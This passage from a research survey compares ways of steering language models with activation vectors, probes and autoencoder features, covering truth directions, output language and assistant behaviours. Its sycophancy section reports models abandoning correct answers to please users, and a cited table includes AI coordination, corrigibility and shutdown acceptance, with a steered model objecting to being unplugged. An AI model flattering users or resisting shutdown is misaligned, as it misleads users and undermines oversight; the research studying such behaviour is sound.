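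Negation also exposes a problem with training on affirmative statements alone. In the early layers of the 13B model, the axis that separates true from false city statements is reversed for their negations. The two axes become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". If t is the truth direction and c the association direction, affirmative statements give t + c and negated ones give t − c, so averaging the two gives t.

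Adding negated city statements improved accuracy, mainly on negated translations, and strengthened the mean-difference edit in all four columns. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also made the probes more accurate on translations, but it reduced the edit's effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Accuracy therefore does not reliably predict steering strength, even between two vectors made by the same method.

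### The comparison at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with a control for dose. They varied λ in

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ,

where Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups. A small λ gives a probe that cancels unrelated variation, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They then compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

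On TruthfulQA, the best probes scored a random true answer above a random false one 96% to 97% of the time. Used as steering vectors, directions at about the same λ increased the model's preference for the true answer only 21% as much as the mean difference did in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No direction between the two ends clearly beat the mean difference. These results are the best evidence that stronger edits alone do not explain the 2023 result.

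The mean difference did not always steer best, though. In the main test, the steering prompt began with an instruction that was missing from the text used to fit the directions. When Sadeghi and Becker removed it, the probe-like direction still had only 29% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 19% in Qwen, but it had 130% in Gemma, because the mean difference had lost about two thirds of its effect there. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but when the fitting and steering texts matched, this advantage remained only in Qwen. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default, and trying a few intermediate values of λ takes little compute.

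These edits were also very weak. Their KL divergence on neutral text was about 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.27 for the mean difference in the LLaMA-7B test. The two studies measured it slightly differently, but the gap is so large that the new result may not hold for edits strong enough to change many answers. Sadeghi and Becker measured shifts in the probabilities of given answers and did not have the models write their own.

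How much the choice matters depends on the angle between the two vectors. For honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the logistic regression weights and the mean difference have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the groups overlap more, since it then optimises the separation between them. Better separation helps detection, but the TruthfulQA results give little reason to expect it to improve steering.

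The theoretical case for the mean difference is also weaker than it sounds. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if every matched pair differs by the ideal vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas a classifier may only approximate it. This result depends heavily on an assumption that real pairs don't meet, since they differ by varying amounts and in varying directions.

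The more basic finding that truth directions affect a model's output has held up on newer models. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering with mass-mean vectors reversed the true-or-false label in almost all cases on Mistral, SmolLM and LLaMA models, with Qwen as the exception. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction learned from 200 questions shifted results on 617 others by 9.1 percentage points between its strongest negative and positive settings. A random direction shifted them by −0.8 points and an orthogonal one by −0.3, but neither shift was statistically significant.

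### How far truth directions transfer

Probes trained on affirmative statements can still fail on negated ones, depending on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly always right on affirmative statements and nearly always wrong on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. A truth vector taken from an early layer would therefore probably push negated statements the wrong way.

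A model may represent whether a negated statement is true without using that information in its answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes recovered the truth of every negated statement from two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. OLMo 2's answers reflected this information only weakly, and Apertus's answers tended to be the reverse of the truth. A probe trained on simple statements also ranked the negated ones backwards in both models. Fine-tuning corrected the models' answers.

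Harder statements cause failures that changing the layer does not fix. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but a probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city claims. Arithmetic probes also got worse with each added operation. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the probe's direction by nearly a right angle.

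Studies disagree about whether one direction can cover many kinds of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine similarity above 0.31 between any pair of mean-difference-style vectors from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on a mixture of tasks still do poorly on a new task. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and that a single probe trained on all the paper's datasets worked on all of them.

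The results are compatible because the 2025 study left the test task out of its mixed training data, while the successful joint probe had seen examples of every kind. A direction that covers many known kinds of truth can exist even if no one can find it from other kinds. The probes of Ying and colleagues failed in this way on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer for the user's. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on these lies.

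A low cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two probes classify differently. Activations hardly vary along most directions, and weights on those directions change the cosine without changing any classification. Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data, and this weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. With centred data, their measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores. A probe would be expected to transfer well if its scores agree with those of a probe trained on the new data, so the measure describes good transfer more than it explains it.

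Changes in wording and format also make truthfulness probes less reliable. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes became less accurate as statements moved away from familiar phrasing, although asking the model for the probability that a statement was true was even less robust. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) finds that probes transfer well from single statements to short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asks the model to think about truth and lies improved transfer considerably.

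Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Across truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance, and a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Some of the larger loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the test material less well than neutral text.

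### What steering does to wrong answers

Directions that detect truth broadly may be poor at changing answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 improves the odds of the correct answer by only about 5%. The general direction also mixed facts with sycophancy, and all these directions were classifier weights. A mean difference over the same datasets might have steered better, so the experiment does not rule out steering with a general truth direction.

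The gains were largest where the model already favoured the correct answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. They steered with the mean difference between questions a model could not answer correctly in six attempts and questions it could. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma when the wrong answer varied between attempts, but only by 5, 4 and 2 points when the model repeated the same wrong answer. Steering also made the models decline 7%, 3% and 1% of the questions they had answered correctly.

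Some wrong answers came from questions that the model answered correctly in at least one other attempt, so it was able to produce the correct answer. The edit corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these wrong answers, and a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

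## Chosen neurons and features against difference vectors for concepts and output languages

Steering rarely gives a model facts it lacks, but a capable language model can already write about a bridge or answer in German. To elicit behaviors like these, a researcher can compute a difference vector or choose a single neuron or feature and increase its activation by hand.

### Setting one number by hand

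Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They then fitted a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it relied mostly on a single unit. Fixing this "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value while the network generated text made the reviews positive or negative, respectively. They showed this with sample texts and did not measure what else changed.

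In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found a sparse autoencoder feature in the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

Training produces both neurons and features, so the hand-designed part of the edit is choosing which one to change and what value to give it. Clamping a feature with direction d from activation z to c adds (c − z)d to the model's activations. Where the feature is inactive, z is 0, so clamping adds the fixed vector cd. A clamped feature is therefore a kind of steering vector, and how well it works compared with a difference vector depends on how good the available feature directions are and how well someone chooses among them.

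Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, looked for side effects by steering the same model with 29 features related to social bias. The model kept most of its general ability at strengths between about −5 and +5 but lost it quickly outside that range. Steering within the range shifted the model's answers to questions about bias, but not only in the intended area. For example, a feature that seemed to represent awareness of gender bias also changed measured age bias.

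### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with other methods on a much larger scale. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small chat models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were descriptions that language models had written for autoencoder features, and many were narrow, such as error messages in code. For each concept, the basic autoencoder method steers with the feature that the description was written for.

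The other methods learned from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the first group by answering instructions and working the concept into its answers. Gemma wrote the second group by answering other instructions normally, and every concept used this same second group. The texts are not matched pairs, because the two groups differ in subject and author. Each difference vector therefore probably captures some of the difference between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's, as well as the concept.

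GPT-4o-mini also judged the steered answers, giving each 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction following and fluency, the three parts of the AxBench score. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples. A model with an alcohol feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. It lost a point for fluency and scored 1.5. With a China feature turned up, a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

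Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single steering vector both to detect the concept and to make texts containing it more likely.

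| Method | Detection | Steering score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference beat the described features, but its advantage was smaller than the averages alone would imply. When the two were compared on each concept separately, the mean difference won 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, similar to the results of the truthfulness experiments. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

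ReFT-r1 is the most informative row because it adds one vector to the activations, exactly as the mean difference does, but scores more than twice as high. A single direction can therefore do much better than either the mean difference or the features, so their ranking only compares two weak choices of direction.

In their main test, Wu and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activations. Clamping the features instead lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088. This is surprising, because the two edits are identical wherever the feature is inactive, and a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens. The published clamping formula may explain the drop, because it subtracts the feature's raw score, w · a, without the bias and threshold that normally set inactive features to zero. If the experiments followed the formula, the size of the edit varied from token to token even where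 the feature was off, and the low average score would not be evidence against clamping as Anthropic used it.

### Features that respond and features that act

Descriptions of features usually come from the texts that activate them, which may be the wrong evidence for choosing a feature to steer with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track what the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes next. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary". Turning it up does nothing at first and then makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Turning up a feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produces a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

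To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most when they pass it straight to the model's output layer. They then turn the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they calculate

(1 − r/|V|) × p.

The output score is how much the edit raises this value. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, and the score is essentially the increase in probability. Computing it takes one forward pass per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

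In the first half of the network, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of favoured tokens per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, since the same tokens define the score and measure success. AxBench is a better test because its judge rates how well the text expresses a concept described in words.

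| Gemma-2-9B | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues, all features | Output score ≥ 0.01 | Output score ≥ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.338 | 0.546 |
| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.454 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improves steering two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered features with the scores of Wu and colleagues. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total rise over Wu and colleagues' scores occurred before any filtering, so something else in the setup made a large difference. One possible cause is the size of the edit, which Arad and colleagues base on the strongest feature activation in the current prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues use the steered feature's highest recorded activation.

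Because AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, the filter also removes the concept of every feature it discards. The filtered averages cover only the remaining concepts, while the averages for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts.

A later test is less favourable to the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge which features would steer well, using descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it averaged the steering score over filter thresholds that ranged from keeping all the concepts to keeping few. The new filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The output score's benefit may depend on the model,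 which was smaller here than in the table, or it may be limited to strict thresholds.

Other selection rules rank features by how strongly their activations correlate with the target behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the top-ranked features do not give the best steering. An autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, and the study reports that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe steer about equally well. A strict ranking can therefore leave out useful parts of the concept.

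### Labels from people instead of a language model

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that many features had poor descriptions, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
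2. Predict a tag, such as "baseball", whenever this share exceeds a threshold.
3. Score the predictions with a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the resulting features in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. With tags from several of the eleven forums, the average AxBench score was about as high as the 0.58 to 0.60 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA on the same model, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the layer 17 results are a partial check for overfitting.

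Clamping and finer tuning of the strength were not enough to produce the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say that they chose a separate strength for each feature while AxBench used one throughout, but Wu and colleagues state that they also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench. More importantly, when Jørgensen and Hansen applied their own steering procedure to 100 random features with the original descriptions, the scores were close to the low ones in AxBench. These baseline scores also conflict with the much higher unfiltered scores of Arad and colleagues, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

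The choice of features and labels mattered most. Using autoencoders with fewer active features made little difference, and removing the output score from the procedure lowered performance only modestly. The selected features steered better than random ones even when the judge used their original descriptions, so selection helped on its own. The new labels probably helped too, because they nearly closed the gap between steering and prompting in the concept ratings.

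This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do, but it does not show that they match LoRA. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics that some feature matched especially well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. They did not compute a mean difference from the tagged posts, which would have taken little work and allowed a comparison of the two kinds of direction on equal terms. The procedure also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right.

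### Matched prompts against single features

The negative examples in AxBench put the mean difference at a disadvantage. Xie (2025) avoided this problem in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* by running Gemma-2-9B on the same prompts with and without an added formatting instruction and averaging the differences in activations. To choose features, Xie took those most active at the end of each prompt with the instruction and removed any that were also among the most active without it. The table shows how often the steered model followed the format when the prompt did not ask for it.

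| Format | Instruction in the prompt | Mean difference | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| All lowercase | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| All uppercase | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |

Neither method works better in every case. Three candidate features for JSON, a structured data format, all had descriptions that mentioned JSON, but their success rates were 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. The best feature for uppercase had a description about rules in user agreements. Legal text often contains capitals, so the description may be accurate about what activates the feature without capturing its effect on the output.

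Choosing a feature from the most active ones failed for instructions to include a particular word, because those features were nearly the same with and without the instruction. A mean difference can still work in this case because the change does not have to be concentrated in one feature. For instructions to answer in one of ten other languages, the two methods did about equally well.

### Thirty-two output languages

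Output language is easier to grade than most concepts because software can identify the language of a text. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, took 70 open-ended questions, translated them into 31 other languages and had native speakers correct the translations. For each target language, they steered a model's answers to all 2,240 versions of the questions. Their score is again a harmonic mean,

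S = 2FR / (F + R),

where F is the share of answers in the target language and R is the relevance of the answers. A second language model rated relevance from 0 to 2 without regard to the language, and the team rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. One in 32 questions is already in the target language, so an edit that does nothing has an F of about 3% and a score of about 6 out of 100.

The hand-designed edit in this study uses neurons instead of autoencoder features. The selection method, LAPE, comes from Tang and colleagues (2024). It measures how often each neuron is active on text in each language, using 10 million tokens per language, and converts these rates into shares qᵢ that add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy,

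H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ,

which is low when a neuron is active mainly in a few languages. With four languages, a neuron that is active on 40% of German tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the others has an entropy of 0.33. If it were equally active in all four, the entropy would be 1.39. The method keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy.

To steer towards German, the team either adds each German neuron's average activation on German text to its current value or replaces the current value with that average. They can also set the neurons for other languages to zero, which worked better than activating the German ones alone. The team designs the form of the edit by hand but uses statistics to choose the neurons and their values.

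These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with every figure out of 100.

| Method | In target language | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-selective neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Prompt with an English instruction | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Prompt with an instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
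| Mean difference on autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The scores in the last column combine the two averages beside them. Averaging the 32 separate language scores instead gives the same order: 81.9 for the mean difference, 77.9 for the neurons, 41.5 for the probe and 37.6 for the autoencoder method. The mean difference did better than the neurons in 23 languages and worse in eight.

The mean difference did poorly in languages that are probably rare in the model's training data. It scored 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese, 32.9 for Georgian, 42.1 for Kazakh and 49.8 for Swahili, and both kinds of prompt scored higher in all five. If the model seldom writes a language well, its activations on text in that language may not yield a useful steering vector.

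The low scores for prompting should be interpreted cautiously. Llama answered in English only 3.7% of the time when the prompt asked for English, barely more than the share of questions that were already in English. Yet it answered in German 55.7% of the time when an English instruction asked for German. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute such failures to the model ignoring or misreading the instruction, but the English result is so low that the prompts may also have been faulty. On a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, prompting scored highest with 90.2 and 88.9, followed by the neurons with 84.2 and the mean difference with 83.1. Steering therefore outperformed prompting only on Llama, and the two best steering methods were about equal.

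### Directions or tuning

The gap between the mean difference and the probe is the hardest to explain by tuning. On Llama, both methods edit layer 20 with a vector of length 5 and leave relevance at about 85, but the mean difference produces the target language more than twice as often. Linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance as in the earlier analysis of filters and patterns, scored only 23.6. These results suggest that the vector's direction affects how well steering works.

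However, these results don't show that the probe was at its best. Its average covers a wide range, from 96.0% of answers in the target language for English to 4.8% for Greek. Relevance was still 85, so a stronger edit might have switched more languages before ruining the text. On Aya, the team used a length of 10 for the mean difference but only 5 for the probe at the same layer. The probe changed the language of few answers, and relevance stayed at 93.8. The mean difference also used 10 million tokens per language, and the probe used 100,000 samples per class. The formula for the mean difference subtracts the average for the source language, while the probe contrasts the target with a mixture of languages. If the team computed a separate vector for each pair of languages, the mean difference had information that the probe lacked.

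The low score for autoencoders is less informative still, because the method in the table does not select any features. It subtracts the average feature activations for the source language from those for the target language and converts the result back into ordinary activations. An autoencoder's decoder is linear, so before rescaling this gives

(μ_target − μ_source) − (e_target − e_source),

where μ is the average activation for a language and e is the average part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The vector is the ordinary mean difference with some of it missing. If the missing part is small, the two vectors from the same layer should steer in much the same way. If it is large, the autoencoder represents languages poorly, which is plausible because its training data may cover some of them thinly. Neither case shows how well a single chosen feature would do. Gurgurov and colleagues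 cite work by Chou and colleagues (2025) in which changing one feature produced the target language in up to 90% of cases.

The tuning was also uneven. Ready-made autoencoders existed for only five of Llama's layers, and the team used layer 25 for the autoencoder method and layer 20 for the mean difference. According to the study's text, the autoencoder method worked best at a strength of 15, but the list of settings gives 5. If the list is correct, the published score may be well below the method's best. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accept that the mean difference performed better as a complete procedure. They argue that the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder's features because the methods also differed in layers and selection.

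AxBench has almost the opposite weakness. It fixed the layer for all methods and tuned the strength separately for each concept, but its features depended on unreliable descriptions and its difference vectors came from unmatched texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these influences. It would combine several autoencoders with the same selection rules, include directions computed from ordinary activations, and give every method the same labels and amount of tuning. Each method would then have a curve showing how much of the model's other behaviour it preserves at each level of success on the target, instead of one score at a single strength.

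## Sycophancy and other assistant behaviours, and what the pairs contain

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to define and detect than whether a text is in German, which a program can check. The two members of a pair can differ by a letter, a sentence or a whole answer, and this choice affects what the difference vector does.

### Pairs that differ by one letter

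Panickssery and colleagues made the difference between the two prompts in each pair as small as possible. In one of their questions, a committed Sikh asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. Answer A calls Sikh teachings essential for spiritual fulfilment, and answer B calls them one route among several. The two prompts differ only in the final answer letter, where the team recorded the activations.

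The letter has no meaning of its own, but it commits the model to a position. When the team let Llama 2 continue writing, it endorsed the user's faith after A and mentioned other spiritual paths after B. The activations at the letter therefore probably encode the position that the continuation will support.

The team made vectors for seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 pairs for each. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and the free-form figures are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10. Each cell lists the results with the vector subtracted, with no edit and with the vector added.

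| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
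| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the method consistently steers all the behaviours in multiple-choice tests, but sycophancy is an exception. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.69 to 0.62, and from 0.63 to 0.60 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In free-form answers, it raised the sycophancy rating, but only to 1.26 out of 10. The refusal vector had a clear effect on multiple-choice answers and none on free-form ones. A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers, the format it came from, therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on free-form ones.

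The "survival instinct" vector appears to have the wrong sign for its name, and its row seems to measure acceptance of shutdown. The team told GPT-4 to give high marks for being comfortable with shutdown. In their example, the model told the user to go ahead and unplug it when the vector had a positive coefficient, and objected when the coefficient was negative.

The team also compared steering with fine-tuning and found that training on sycophantic multiple-choice answers did not carry over to free-form answers, whereas steering did. However, the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions. It had not learned the behaviour even in the multiple-choice format, so the result is weak evidence that steering generalises better.

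To test whether steering removes knowledge, Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model 570 MMLU questions with two possible answers each. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.59 to 0.65 with a vector added, and 0.57 to 0.64 with one subtracted. They consider these changes insignificant, but guessing would score 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The two lowest scores came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which a developer might want to do. The model may only have become less confident, without losing knowledge, because the test measured probability and not the share of correct answers.

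Subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly raised the same model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, from 0.60 without steering to 0.62. Adding the vector lowered the score to 0.57.

### Questions that move the wrong way

An average can hide the fact that a vector works on some questions and has the opposite effect on others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured the effect on each question separately. It tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using the same kind of letter pairs for 40 datasets, most of which concern a model's opinions, personality or attitude to its own goals.

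A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For each question, Tan and colleagues calculated

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

at seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

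Every dataset had a wide spread of slopes, and in several, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on nearly half the questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Answers moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A vector with no connection to the behaviour would probably move about half the answers the wrong way, so by this measure the worst vectors were no better than arbitrary ones.

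The answer letter is part of the explanation. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 because of the behaviour, and also raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by 1.5. Then m rises by 2.0 when A is the matching answer and falls by 1.0 when B is. With equal numbers of each, m rises by 0.5 on average but falls on half the questions. This could also explain why the slopes in some datasets form two separate clusters.

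Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training pairs but still found such biases. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when B was the matching answer, and a self-awareness dataset was easier to steer when A was. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". An ordinary preference for one letter cannot produce these differences, because it adds the same amount to m at every coefficient and leaves the slope unchanged. Balancing the pairs does not control how the later layers respond to the vector.

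The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explain much of the variation in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others. Free-form answers don't begin with a choice of letter, so they may avoid this bias, but Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

### Vectors under changed instructions

In the same study, Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors still work when the prompt contains an instruction about the behaviour. One dataset contains questions about whether the model believes humans are watching it. They extracted a vector from the ordinary questions, then applied it after telling the model "You believe you are being watched by humans", or the opposite. In harder tests, they extracted the vector under a system message that encouraged the behaviour and applied it to prompts in which the user discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

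Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts usually remained easy under the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Although the order of the datasets was similar, steering became weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the quality of transfer was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Even this weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

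Steering also worked well on largely the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Each model had its own vector, as in the cheese-vector experiments on related networks, so only the procedure transferred.

### Which properties of the pairs predict success

If the dataset matters so much, rewriting the pairs might help. Braun and colleagues tried seven designs, each using one or more of three elements: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. The test questions always had the same plain format.

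All seven designs produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. But cosine similarities between vectors from different designs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 share one useful direction in equal proportion and are otherwise unrelated, the component along that direction is only about a quarter of each vector's length (0.26² ≈ 0.07). The rest would come from the wording of the pairs. Several different directions may also have the same effect on the answer.

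Adding more pairs of the same kind to a set of 200 to 500 is unlikely to help much, because vectors from different random samples of that size already had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied too much to show differences between the designs.

Two measurements on the training pairs did predict which datasets would steer well. The first was how closely the individual differences point in the direction of their average. The second was how well the average vector separates the two groups. Braun and colleagues projected each activation onto the line through the two group means and calculated

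d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[½(σ₊² + σ₋²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions on that line. If the means are at +1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher values of both measures went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that both relationships are statistically significant.

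This is consistent with the earlier finding that accurate probes often steer badly, because those experiments compared different directions for the same data, whereas Braun and colleagues always used the mean difference and compared datasets. Their measurements take little compute and can identify behaviours that one vector is unlikely to control. Braun and colleagues did not test whether removing the pairs that are poorly aligned with the average would improve a poor vector.

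### Spoken agreement and a random direction

A pair can also describe the behaviour in words. Fel and colleagues compared three vectors for sycophancy in the open language model OLMo 3 7B. In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question and the user then objects, for example by saying that the answer is wrong and the model should acknowledge the mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer.

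Two of the vectors came from paired replies to the same objection. In the letter-only pairs, one reply gave the letter the user wanted and the other kept the original letter. The spoken pairs added a short statement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response". The third vector, which Blank and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026, came from two versions of the model, one from before a stage of preference training and one from after it. It was the later version's average activations minus the earlier version's, on conversations in which the later version gave in.

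The vector from the spoken pairs was the most effective. It moved the sycophancy rate between 90% and 0%, depending on the coefficient, while a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. Replies steered with this vector also remained more coherent than those steered with the other vectors, judged by their length, whether they contained a recognisable answer, and whether they had shrunk to single letters.

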